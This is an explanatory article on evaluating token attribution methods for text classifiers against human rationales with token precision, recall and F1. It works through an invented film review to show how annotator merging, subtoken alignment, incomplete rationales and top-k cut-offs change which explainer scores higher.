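# Scoring token attributions for text classifiers against sentence-level human rationales with precision, recall and F1

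## Attributions, human rationales and the three scores

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam or not spam. Most classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled. Many of the most accurate are neural networks, whose internal numbers don't show in a readable way why a text was put in one category rather than another. Token attribution methods are one family of methods that try to explain these decisions. They give each word in a text a number for how much it counted in the classifier's decision. Researchers often display these numbers as coloured highlights, which is why attributions are also called saliency maps. To judge the highlights, researchers compare them with the passages that human annotators marked because they think those passages justify the label. Precision, recall and F1, which are also used to evaluate the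 classifier itself, measure how much the two sets of marks overlap.

"Word" is a slight simplification, because classifiers work on tokens, and a token can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. *Words and Tokens* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the main reason for using parts of words. The number of different words keeps growing as one collects more text, so any fixed list of whole words leaves some out, but parts can be combined into words the model has never processed. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and computes with those.

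### How a token gets its number

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define an attribution as a list of contributions, one for each input feature, relative to a baseline, which is an input that represents the absence of information. For text, the features are tokens, and the baseline can be an embedding of all zeros. Some attribution methods have no explicit baseline, but all of them assign one number to each token.

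The simplest method uses the gradient, which measures how fast the classifier's output changes as the numbers in a token's embedding change. The gradient has one value for each of those numbers, so the researcher has to combine the values into a single score for the token, for instance by averaging them, or by multiplying each by the matching number in the embedding and summing the products. The gradient can be zero even when the input has affected the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example in which the output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2, the gradient and the attribution are both zero, although the variable caused the entire rise in the output.

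Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the real input, then multiplies that average by the difference between the input and the baseline. The attributions add up to the difference between the output for the text and the output for the baseline.

LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), computes attributions without access to the network's internals. It deletes random sets of words from the text, records the classifier's output for each altered copy, and fits a linear model to the results, with most weight on the copies closest to the original. A word's attribution is its coefficient in the linear model.

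SHAP also works by leaving tokens out. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for splitting a joint payoff among players. One starts with no tokens known, adds them one at a time, and records how much each addition changes the expected output. That change depends on the order, so Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, average it over all possible orders. An exact calculation is infeasible for a text of 100 tokens, so practical versions approximate the average by sampling or regression.

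Finally, attention weights are a by-product of running a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer combines information from different tokens as a weighted average, and the attention weights are the weights each token receives in that average. They are never negative, so they cannot show that a word counted against the label. Researchers have long disagreed about whether they explain anything at all. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that attention weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of importance, and that very different weights could yield equivalent predictions.

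These methods work differently, so, as expected, their scores differ. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, ran seven variants on one text with a sentiment classifier. All seven gave the word "questionable" a high score, but only the two attention variants ranked "popular" highest, and only LIME and gradient-times-input identified a negative contribution. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, report a larger comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. Sarpong and Commey trace much of this disagreement to choices that users rarely see, such as what it means for a word to be "absent".

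### What people mark

A human rationale is the part of a text that a person marked as evidence for its label. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, collected rationales for film reviews. To justify a negative label, annotators highlighted the words and phrases that would tell someone not to see the film; the instructions gave "don't go see this movie" as one example. The highlights were used in training as hints about which words mattered, and at the largest training size they raised the classifier's accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%.

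Human rationales also serve as a standard for evaluating attributions. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) write in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* that people already supply the labels for these tasks, so it makes intuitive sense to treat their reasons as authoritative too.

The granularity of a rationale is the size of the unit that annotators mark as evidence, and it varies between datasets. In e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which one sentence may imply or contradict the other, annotators highlighted individual words. The film-review annotators mostly marked phrases. In MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, a rationale is the two to four whole sentences that a reader needs to answer a question. An attribution method gives each token a number in all three cases, so scoring it against sentence-level rationales means comparing individual tokens with whole sentences.

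Agreement with such marks measures plausibility, which researchers in this field try to distinguish from faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. Either can occur without the other. Suppose a classifier has learned that reviews naming a certain studio tend to be negative. An attribution that highlights the studio's name is then faithful, but most readers would find it unconvincing. An explanation can also be plausible without being faithful. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text* (2025), on classifiers that infer the primary site of a cancer, takes medical experts' rationales to be highly plausible but warns that they may not be faithful. In practice,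 researchers usually reduce "convincing" to something they can count. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), on hate speech, defines plausibility as how well the model's rationales align with human annotations, and uses token F1 as one of its measures.

Scoring attributions against human rationales helps people choose among attribution methods that disagree, because the rationales provide a standard independent of the methods. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) uses them this way. Attention agreed best with people on the English dataset HateXplain, with a token F1 of 0.60, while LIME came first on BullySent, which mixes Hindi and English, with 0.45, so the choice may have to be made separately for each dataset. The test also checks whether highlights look sensible before users see them. *Cross-Modal Rationale Transfer for Explainable Humanitarian Classification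 on Social Media* (2026) scores highlights on tweets with token F1 and also asks people whether the highlights help them identify the category. Odd highlights can expose a bad classifier, too. Ribeiro and colleagues examined one that distinguished messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94% accuracy, and LIME showed that it relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from the message headers. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, describe human rationales as a tool for assessing whether a model learns a label for the right reasons or relies on shortcuts in the dataset.

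### Precision, recall and F1 over tokens

The scores need two sets of tokens from the same text. One is the human rationale, written as a gold mask: 1 for every token inside the marked passage, 0 for every other. ("Gold" is the field's word for human answers that serve as the reference.) The other is the selection, the tokens that the attribution counts as important once somebody has applied a cut-off to its numbers. Each token then falls into one of four groups:

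- true positive (TP): selected, and inside the rationale
- false positive (FP): selected, but outside the rationale
- false negative (FN): inside the rationale, but not selected
- true negative (TN): neither selected nor inside the rationale

Precision is the share of the selection that lies inside the rationale. Recall is the share of the rationale that the selection covers.

Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

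Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Putting the two definitions into that expression and cancelling gives a form that is easier to compute and to reason about:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The denominator is the number of selected tokens plus the number of tokens in the rationale. True negatives are deliberately left out. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, illustrate the problem with accuracy, the share of all items on which the two sides agree, using a program that looks for the 100 tweets about a pie company among a million. If it answers "not about pie" every time, it is 99.99% accurate but has a recall of zero. They also explain that the harmonic mean is closer to the smaller of two numbers than the ordinary average is, so high precision cannot make up for poor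 recall. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) compute all three scores over single tokens in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human rationales.

### One review, two explainers

Take an invented film review of 100 tokens, in four sentences of 25 tokens each, and let every word and every punctuation mark count as one token. The first sentence introduces the film and its cast, the second retells the opening, and the fourth mentions the music and the running time. A classifier labels the review negative, which is correct. An annotator looks for the evidence and marks the third sentence, all of it and nothing else:

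> The plot is a tedious mess, the jokes are painfully unfunny, and by the second hour I was bored enough to leave.

That is 22 words, two commas and a full stop. The gold share, the fraction of the text inside the rationale, is 0.25. This is an ordinary value for rationales made of sentences: Carton and colleagues report averages of 22.9% for MultiRC and 24.0% for FEVER, a dataset of factual claims with passages that support or refute them. (For the film reviews with marked phrases the figure is 11.3%.)

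Suppose two attribution methods explain the classifier's decision. Explainer A selects five tokens: "tedious", "mess", "painfully", "unfunny" and "bored". Explainer B selects 25. Fifteen are in the marked sentence: "plot", "is", "a", "tedious", "mess", "jokes", "are", "painfully", "unfunny", "second", "hour", "was", "bored", "enough" and "leave". The other ten are scattered over the rest of the review, and some are names from the cast list.

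| | Explainer A | Explainer B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens selected | 5 | 25 |
| True positives | 5 | 15 |
| False positives | 0 | 10 |
| False negatives | 20 | 10 |
| True negatives | 75 | 65 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Recall | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| F1 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

F1 is 10/30 for A and 30/50 for B, so a results table that reported only F1 would show B as clearly better.

Much of the margin comes from the F1 formula, though. Both explainers have an arithmetic mean of precision and recall of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.80. F1 is also one member of a family, Fβ, in which β sets how much recall counts relative to precision, with the two counting equally at β = 1. A scores higher when β is below about 0.45, which favours precision.

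Reading the highlights doesn't settle whether A or B is better either. A reader might underline any of the words that A selected, and A's 20 misses include two commas, a full stop, "by" and three instances of "the", which are in the rationale only because the annotator marked a whole sentence. With only five tokens, A could cover at most a fifth of that sentence. But the annotator did mark the whole sentence, and "bored enough to leave" is stronger evidence than "bored". B recovers almost all of that phrase. It also highlights ten tokens in passages where the annotator found no evidence, and a user would have to work out why an actor's name should count against a film.

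So which of the two is the better explainer?

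## How human marks become a yes/no target for each token

The gold mask for the film review was easy to write because one person had marked one whole sentence and every word counted as one token. Real datasets take more work. Researchers collect marks from one or more people, merge them if there are several, transfer the result to the word pieces that the model processes, and label each piece 1 or 0. Their choices in these steps can change which of two explainers scores higher.

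### Collecting the marks

How much people mark depends on their instructions. Zaidan and colleagues told their film-review annotators that they need not mark everything and could skim a plot summary even if that meant missing some evidence. Among four people who followed broadly the same approach, the one who marked least averaged about 5 passages per review and the one who marked most averaged about 11. One author marked all 1,800 reviews used in the learning experiments, so those masks reflect one person's habits.

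Some datasets have stricter rules for highlighting. In e-SNLI, annotators had to highlight at least one word in the first sentence if it implied the second (entailment), and at least one word in each sentence if the two contradicted each other. If neither held (neutral), they could highlight words only in the second sentence. This probably helps explain why the rationales cover close to 40% of the tokens in entailment pairs and only 16% in neutral pairs, as Carton and colleagues report.

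For some labels, annotators have nothing to mark. *X-MuTeST* (2026), a hate-speech benchmark in three languages, sets every token of a non-hateful post to 0. Recall is then undefined (0/0), and F1 is 0 for any selection of one or more tokens. Researchers therefore have to leave such texts out of the average or adopt a convention for scoring them.

Some masks are computed from sentiment ratings instead of evidence marked by people. For the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film-review snippets, annotators rated the sentiment of every phrase, and an algorithm turns these ratings into a mask. As Kamp and colleagues describe it, the algorithm starts with the whole sentence and works down through its grammatical parts, keeping a phrase if it has a higher sentiment score than any of its parts.

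### Merging several annotators

Suppose three people mark phrases in the third sentence of the film review, and nothing elsewhere:

- Annotator 1: "tedious mess", "painfully unfunny", "bored enough to leave"
- Annotator 2: "a tedious mess", "the jokes are painfully unfunny"
- Annotator 3: "painfully unfunny", "by the second hour I was bored enough to leave"

The union contains every token that at least one person marked. A majority vote keeps the tokens that at least two of the three people marked, which here are "tedious mess", "painfully unfunny" and "bored enough to leave". The intersection keeps only the tokens that all three marked, "painfully unfunny". Explainers A and B select the same tokens as before.

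| Merging rule | Tokens set to 1 | F1 of A | F1 of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union | 18 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Majority vote | 8 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Intersection | 2 | 0.57 | 0.15 |

B scores higher under the union and A scores higher under the other two rules, although neither the highlights nor the annotators' marks have changed. Adding annotators can only enlarge the union and shrink the intersection, and one person who marks a different passage can leave the intersection empty. A majority vote is less sensitive to a single person, and DeYoung and colleagues used one for each token when a text had several annotators.

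The choice matters most where people disagree, as they often do about hate speech. *Disagreeing Rationales* reports rationale agreement of 0.49 for the English dataset HateXplain and 0.62 for the Portuguese HateBRXplain, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. *X-MuTeST* increased agreement before merging by holding extra guidance sessions and having annotators mark the data again. This makes the masks more consistent, though some of the lost disagreement may have been legitimate.

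Kamp and colleagues trained classifiers on two versions of HateXplain, one with the union of the annotators' marks and one with the intersection. The union mostly helped more. All four models also kept their confidence better on the union rationales when the rest of the text was deleted. They infer that words that only some annotators marked carry useful information. However, some of the union's advantage in the deletion test is automatic, because a larger mask leaves more of the text in place. Rationales that are useful for training are also not necessarily a good standard for scoring.

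"Majority vote" can also mean different things. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) keeps a token if at least 50% of the annotators who gave a rationale marked it. A token therefore needs two votes when three annotators gave rationales but only one when two did, which makes the mask the union of their marks. If Annotator 1 had marked nothing in the film review, the mask would have grown from 8 tokens to 18. Rationales can easily be missing in hate speech data, since a person who finds a post harmless has nothing to mark.

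Another option is to average the marks, as *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026) does for hateful posts. "Unfunny" gets 1, "bored" gets 2/3 and "jokes" gets 1/3. Averaging preserves the disagreement and works well as a training target, but standard precision and recall need a yes or no for each token, so somebody still has to choose a threshold.

### From marked words to the model's tokens

People highlight words or stretches of characters, while most current classifiers split words into smaller pieces called subtokens. Kamp and colleagues give every character the label of its word, run the tokeniser, and then combine the character labels within each subtoken. Eilertsen and colleagues do much the same for datasets that store rationales as character spans, using the start and end positions that the tokeniser records for each subtoken. If a highlight stops halfway through a subtoken, the evaluator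 has to decide whether partial overlap is enough to count the subtoken as highlighted.

Two rules are common for comparing an attribution with the marks. Under the first, each subtoken inherits its word's label and counts separately in the score. Under the second, the labels stay at the word level, and each word takes the highest attribution among its subtokens.

Suppose a tokeniser splits "painfully" into "painful" and "ly", and "unfunny" into "un", "fun" and "ny", but leaves the other words of the film review whole. The original mask of the third sentence now has 28 ones instead of 25. If explainer A selects all the pieces of its five words, it has 8 true positives, and its F1 rises from 0.33 to 16/36, or 0.44. If it selects only "painful" and "fun" from the two split words, it has 5 true positives and an F1 of 10/33, or 0.30. The second rule gives 0.33 in both cases because it counts each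 word once.

The first rule therefore gives more weight to words that the tokeniser splits, which are often rare ones. It also makes scores hard to compare between models, since tokenisers split words differently. Kamp and colleagues mention this problem and see no straightforward solution. Scoring whole words makes the masks comparable, but taking the maximum favours words with many pieces, since each piece is another chance of a high value. It also ignores a piece's strongly negative attribution if another piece is positive. Adding up the pieces is an alternative for methods such as Integrated Gradients, whose attributions are meant to sum to a total, though this too can favour words with many pieces.

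Tokenisers also add markers that no annotator saw. In one Portuguese example from Eilertsen and colleagues, a classifier trained without rationales gave 0.633 of the attention weight to the marker at the start of the text. If the mask assigns that marker a 0 and the marker is eligible for selection, selecting it counts as a false positive even though it isn't one of the text's words. It makes more sense to remove such markers before scoring.

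Long texts raise a further problem. Eilertsen and colleagues cut or pad each mask to the model's maximum input, which they set at 128 tokens for English posts. Cutting rarely matters for short posts. But BERT, the transformer used in many of these studies, accepts 512 tokens at a time, and the film reviews in ERASER average 774 tokens. Cutting an average review at 512 would remove its last third. If researchers also cut the mask, evidence in that third no longer counts. If they keep the full mask, every marked token there counts as a miss, whatever the attribution method. DeYoung and colleagues avoided the limit by running BERT on successive stretches of the text.

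### What the main datasets contain

The texts and marked passages vary greatly in length across the seven ERASER datasets. DeYoung and colleagues give these averages; the last two columns are for the training data.

| Dataset | Usual unit of marking | Tokens per text | Tokens per marked passage | Gold share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | sentence | 4,761 | 39.3 | 1.34% |
| BoolQ | long passage | 3,583 | 110.2 | 6.64% |
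| Movie reviews | phrase | 774 | 7.7 | 9.35% |
| MultiRC | sentence | 303 | 21.5 | 17.4% |
| FEVER | sentence | 327 | 31.3 | 20.0% |
| CoS-E | phrase | 28 | 7.4 | 26.6% |
| e-SNLI | word | 16 | 1.8 | 27.3% |

Evidence Inference consists of full articles about randomised medical trials, and the classifier must decide whether a treatment significantly raised or lowered an outcome, or did not affect it. BoolQ has yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, and CoS-E has multiple-choice questions that require common sense.

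The gold share depends more on the length of the text than on the length of the marks. A marked passage in Evidence Inference is about 20 times as long as one in e-SNLI, but the articles are about 300 times as long, so the gold share is a twentieth as large.

These percentages also differ between papers. For e-SNLI, DeYoung and colleagues report 27.3%, Carton and colleagues 25.2%, and Kamp and colleagues 21%. For MultiRC, DeYoung and colleagues report 17.4% and Carton and colleagues 22.9%. Differences in how the papers split and prepare the texts probably account for much of this. Carton and colleagues, for instance, split at spaces, and in FEVER they count the claim as part of the rationale. Anyone who uses a gold share to interpret a score should compute both from the same masks.

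HateXplain, which isn't part of ERASER, has about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab, each with three annotators. *HateXplain* (2020) introduced it as the first hate-speech benchmark with human explanations. Its gold share is about 19% in Kamp and colleagues' version. They classify the marking as phrase-level, while other papers describe token-level rationales. Both descriptions are reasonable, since people can highlight phrases and the dataset can store them as a 0 or 1 for each token.

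Storing human marks token by token can therefore hide whether people marked phrases or whole sentences. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) computes token precision, recall and F1 on both the film reviews and BeerAdvocate, a dataset of beer reviews. The masks have the same format, but a run of ones is typically a phrase in the film reviews and a whole sentence in the beer reviews.

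### The beer labels record topics

BeerAdvocate is a website where users rate a beer's look, smell, taste and feel, and give it an overall score. In *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews*, McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2012) wanted a program to work out which of these aspects each sentence in a review discusses, and they needed labelled sentences to test it.

McAuley first labelled 100 reviews himself, giving each sentence a single aspect or marking it as ambiguous or irrelevant. The team then paid crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to label 1,000 reviews, 9,245 sentences in all. The workers agreed with the team's own labels in only about 30% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, is

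κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

and came to 0.11. Working backwards, chance agreement must have been about 21%, close to what one would expect from picking one of five aspects at random. McAuley and colleagues considered the result not significantly better than a random annotator.

They then recruited two people through another service, oDesk, after testing them with simple questions about beer. Both labelled the same 1,000 reviews, which took roughly 40 hours. Their kappa was 0.93, and they agreed about as well with McAuley's own 100 reviews. The final labels are therefore a very reliable record of what each sentence is about.

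They are much weaker evidence of why a rating is high or low. McAuley and colleagues reproduce a review that describes a beer's look as "Dark brown with a light tan head, minimal lace and low retention." The reviewer rated the look 4 out of 5, but little in the sentence suggests a high rating. The sentence gets the label "look" because of its subject, and would get the same label if the rating were 1.

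*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016) trained models to predict the rating for one aspect from a few selected words. It then reused these labels, on 994 reviews, to measure the share of the selected words that lay in sentences about that aspect. In "the hop smell was excellent and enticing", from one of its examples, an attribution for the smell rating has a precision of 1 whether it selects "hop" and "smell" or "excellent" and "enticing", though only the second pair shows why the rating might be high.

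Ratings of different aspects are also positively correlated, at 63.5% on average in this dataset, so a classifier could predict the smell rating partly from what the reviewer wrote about taste. An attribution that correctly showed this would lose precision, because the taste sentence has a 0 in the mask for smell. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* reduces the problem by training on reviews whose aspect ratings are less correlated. This makes the model more likely to rely on the right sentence, but the human marks still record a sentence's topic rather than the reason for a rating.

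Later papers nevertheless treat the labels as rationales. In *EDUCE*, Bouchacourt and Denoyer (2019) accurately describe them as indicating which aspect a part of the review covers, but call them "gold rationales" in the same sentence. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* also describes the labels differently, allowing for several aspects per sentence where McAuley and colleagues assigned only one.

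### Sufficient and comprehensive rationales

A 0 in the mask can mean that an annotator considered a word and found it irrelevant, or that the annotator had already marked enough and stopped looking. DeYoung and colleagues distinguish sufficient rationales, which contain enough evidence to justify the label, from comprehensive ones, which contain all of it. (Both words also name tests of how a classifier responds when one deletes parts of a text.)

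*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) states the two conditions formally. Let X be the text, R the rationale, Rᶜ the text without the rationale, and Y the label. R is sufficient if

p(Y | R) = p(Y | X)

so that the rationale alone gives the same prediction as the whole text. It is comprehensive if

H(Y | Rᶜ) ≥ H(Y | R) + h

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and h is a constant. In words, someone who sees only the unmarked text must be clearly less certain of the label than someone who sees the rationale.

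The marked sentence in the film review is sufficient, since nobody who read it would think the review positive. Whether it is comprehensive depends on the rest. Suppose the fourth sentence, which the annotator left unmarked, is this:

> The music is forgettable, and at nearly three hours the film ran so long that several people had walked out before the end.

This is also evidence for a negative label. An explainer C might select A's five words plus "forgettable", "so", "long", "walked" and "out". All ten are reasonable choices, but five of them are false positives against the original mask, so C scores below A. If the annotator had marked both sentences, C would score well above A.

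| Mask | Explainer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third sentence only | A | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Third sentence only | C | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Third and fourth sentences | A | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Third and fourth sentences | C | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

With the incomplete mask, C loses half its precision because it finds evidence that the annotator skipped. A's recall is also misleading, because A covers a fifth of the marked evidence but only a tenth of all the evidence. DeYoung and colleagues therefore treat recall as a direct check on whether an explanation is comprehensive only when the human rationales are comprehensive too. When they aren't, DeYoung and colleagues call recall a noisy check.

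They collected comprehensive rationales for parts of three datasets. In the film reviews, the gold share is 9.35% for the original training annotations and 19.10% for 50 exhaustively annotated validation reviews. If an explainer selected only real evidence, spread evenly over everything the exhaustive annotators would mark, its expected precision against the original marks would be about 9.35/19.10, or 0.49. This estimate assumes that the two sets of reviews are similar and that the exhaustive marks include the original ones.

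In Evidence Inference, the gold share rises from 1.38% to 4.47% on validation data, so the same calculation gives a precision of about 0.31. The increases in the two datasets have different causes. Articles went from about 1.3 marked passages per question to 5, with little change in passage length, so the original annotators had left out whole pieces of evidence. Film reviews went only from about 9 passages to 12, but the average passage grew from 7.7 tokens to 12.8. Much of the extra share in film reviews comes from annotators marking longer passages, which is a weaker sign that the first annotator had missed something.

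Exhaustive marking is expensive. The medical professionals DeYoung and colleagues hired for Evidence Inference took an average of 31 minutes per article, at a cost of about $13. This helps explain why comprehensive rationales usually exist for only a small part of a dataset, and why researchers often infer from a dataset's description whether its marks are complete.

Such inferences can conflict. DeYoung and colleagues consider FEVER's rationales more or less comprehensive by default, but Carton and colleagues don't expect them to be, because each is a single continuous passage that may leave out relevant information. *Teach Me to Explain* (2021), a review of datasets with human explanations, warns against estimating completeness afterwards in this way. It advises against using incomplete rationales to judge explanations that have to cover all the evidence, though it doesn't require every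 human rationale to be comprehensive. If Carton and colleagues are right, some of the tokens counted as false positives on FEVER are sound evidence that nobody marked.

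## Choosing the cut-off that turns scores into selected tokens

An attribution gives each token a score, such as 0.09 or −0.02, so computing precision, recall or F1 first requires a rule for which scores are high enough. The most common rule, top-k, selects the k tokens with the highest scores. Researchers choose k in several ways, and some use a minimum score or a search for peaks instead of top-k.

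### Two rankings of one review

In the film review, explainer A selected 5 tokens and explainer B selected 25. Suppose each selection is the top of a ranking of all 100 tokens. A's ranking begins with "unfunny", "tedious", "bored", "mess" and "painfully". The next five are "leave" and "jokes", also from the marked third sentence, and "forgettable", "long" and "walked" from the fourth, which the annotator left unmarked. Only 9 of the following 40 tokens are in the marked sentence.

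B's ranking looks worse at the top, where it lists "bored", an actor's name, "tedious", "plot" and a second name. Three of these five tokens are marked, but that rate holds down to position 25.

| k | A: marked tokens selected | A: precision | A: recall | A: F1 | B: marked tokens selected | B: precision | B: recall | B: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
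| 10 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 25 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 15 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 16 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 21 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.56 |

A has the higher F1 at k = 5 and k = 10, and B has the higher F1 at k = 25 and k = 50. The original comparison, which gave 0.33 for A and 0.60 for B, used k = 5 for one ranking and k = 25 for the other.

F1 can also stay almost the same when the selection changes a lot. A's F1 is similar at k = 10 and k = 50, although its precision falls from 0.70 to 0.32. *Disagreeing Rationales* lists reliance on fixed thresholds as a weakness of token F1 and IOU F1, a related score that counts overlapping spans.

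### One k for a whole dataset

The simplest rule is to select a fixed number of top-scoring tokens, k. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) gives several examples from earlier work. Jesus and colleagues used k = 6 in a study of fraud analysis. Krishna and colleagues used a quarter of the average sentence length, which came to 11 tokens. Bastings and colleagues used 1 and 2 because they were looking for specific shortcut cues in a closed experiment and knew roughly how many tokens to expect. *Main Predicate and Their Arguments as Explanation Signals For Intent Classification* (2025) uses the top 5 words because its reference explanations typically contain 4 or 5.

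Selecting a fixed number of tokens, k, ignores gaps between their scores. If the fifth and sixth tokens score 0.080 and 0.079 and the seventh scores 0.010, then k = 5 excludes the sixth token even though it scores almost the same as the fifth, and k = 7 includes a token with only an eighth of the fifth token's score.

Many papers set k to the average length of the human rationales in the dataset. This rule comes from ERASER, where DeYoung and colleagues introduced it to choose how many tokens to delete in a faithfulness test. The test deletes the most important tokens and measures how much the classifier's confidence falls. Because the result depends on the number deleted, they also averaged it over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. To compare attributions with human rationales, they instead used AUPRC, which needs no single cut-off. They reported token F1 only for models that select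 tokens themselves.

Later work applied the rule to measuring agreement with human rationales. *ferret* (Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues, 2022), which presents a Python library for comparing attribution methods, cites ERASER and HateXplain for using the average length in token F1. *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME* (2024) cites ERASER for the same rule when it measures the overlap between LIME's selections and human highlights. *Evaluation Metrics*, part of the documentation for another library, EvalxNLP, applies the rule to both token F1 and IOU F1. The rule is a reasonable choice, but ERASER's results don't show that it works well for measuring agreement, because DeYoung and colleagues never used it for that.

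One weakness of using the same k for every sentence is that rationales in the same dataset differ in length. In e-SNLI, annotators highlighted 4 words on average, with a standard deviation of 3. If k is 4 and an annotator marked one word, even a perfect ranking has a precision of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.40. If the annotator marked seven words, a perfect ranking has a recall of 0.57 and an F1 of 0.73.

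The average also depends on which set of marks is used. In a film review of average length, ERASER's original marks cover roughly 72 tokens and its exhaustive marks roughly 148. If k is based on the original marks but the scoring uses the exhaustive ones, recall cannot exceed about one half.

### What the ferret library does

The 2022 paper doesn't fully describe how ferret behaves now. The code still contains a function that scores samples from a dataset and sets k to the average rationale length, with a comment crediting ERASER. But ferret's developers have deprecated that function. Users who call it get a message with instructions to compute the individual evaluations and average them.

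The remaining functions accept k as an optional setting. The example in ferret's *Benchmarking* guide supplies a human rationale but no k, so anyone who copies it gets the library's default instead of the average for their own dataset. The template for adding a dataset also has a default average length of 5, which would be far too short for film reviews with 72 marked tokens. Two papers that both report "token F1, computed with ferret" may therefore have used different cut-offs, and readers can't tell unless the papers state k.

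### Percentages of the text

Setting k as a percentage of the text's length makes it grow with the text. Pruthi and colleagues selected 10% of the input because they assumed that longer texts contain a greater number of important tokens. In the film review, this gives k = 10, and A scores higher.

The assumption is plausible within a dataset but fails badly across datasets. Ten per cent of an average Evidence Inference article is 476 tokens, but annotators marked only about 64, so even a perfect ranking would have a precision of only 0.13. In e-SNLI, annotators marked about 27% of the tokens, so a 10% selection misses most of the rationale even with a perfect ranking.

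Averaging F1 over many percentages avoids having to choose one. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, train a classifier that also scores its input tokens, and one of their measures is the average F1 over 19 cut-offs from 5% to 95%. This average is harder to manipulate than F1 at a single k, but it still favours some rankings over others. For the film review, 14 of the 19 cut-offs select more tokens than the annotator marked, so the average depends mainly on the order of tokens far down the ranking, which helps B.

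### A minimum value

Camburu and colleagues counted a token as important if its attribution was above 0.1, a rule that Kamp and colleagues also describe. Such a rule is attractive because the number of selected tokens can match the number of decisive words, whether a text has one or eight.

Attributions have no common scale. Integrated Gradients, for instance, divides a similar total among more tokens when the text is long. Kamp and colleagues point out that scores tend to shrink as sentences get longer, and a fixed threshold does not adjust for this.

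Even after rescaling, a fixed threshold is harder to pass in longer texts. By default, ferret divides each attribution by the sum of the absolute values, so the absolute values of the results add up to 1. No more than nine tokens can then score above 0.1, however long the text is. In a sentence pair of 21 tokens, a token needs a score of about twice the average absolute value to pass. In a film review of 774 tokens, it needs about 77 times the average, and quite possibly no token scores that high. Top-k avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores, which stays the same when they are all divided by the same positive number.

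### Each text's own gold length

Another rule gives every text its own k, equal to the number of tokens that the annotator marked in it. Brinner and Zarrieß use this for their other F1 score. The selection and the rationale then have the same size:

TP + FP = TP + FN

FP therefore equals FN, so precision, recall and F1 all equal TP/k. The film review has 25 marked tokens, and in the k = 25 row of the table, all three scores are 0.40 for A and 0.60 for B.

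Selecting as many tokens as the human rationale contains avoids the length mismatch that an average or a percentage can cause, but it uses information from the annotation itself. Nobody knows the rationale's length when explaining a new text, so users would see highlights selected by some other rule, and the score is weak evidence of how good those would look. The rule is fairer for comparing rankings, since every attribution method gets the same length. It can't show whether a method's scores indicate how much evidence a text contains, because the annotator has already supplied that information.

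### Negative scores and ties

All these rules need a convention for negative attributions. In ferret, as in most libraries, a positive score means the token counted towards the class being explained, and a negative score means it counted against it. The three common conventions are to sort tokens by signed score, to sort them by absolute score, or to discard those without a positive score and then take the top k.

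The choice can change the whole selection. Attanasio and colleagues show attributions for "Great movie for a great nap!", which a sentiment classifier considers positive with 92% confidence. One version of Integrated Gradients gives all seven tokens negative scores for the positive class:

| Great | movie | for | a | great | nap | ! |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.09 | −0.15 | −0.17 | −0.15 | −0.10 | −0.24 | −0.10 |

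With k = 2, ranking by absolute value selects "nap" and "for". Ranking by signed score selects the first "Great", then either the second "great" or the exclamation mark, which have the same score to two decimal places. The positive-only rule selects nothing, and ferret's code returns an F1 of 0 when no tokens are selected.

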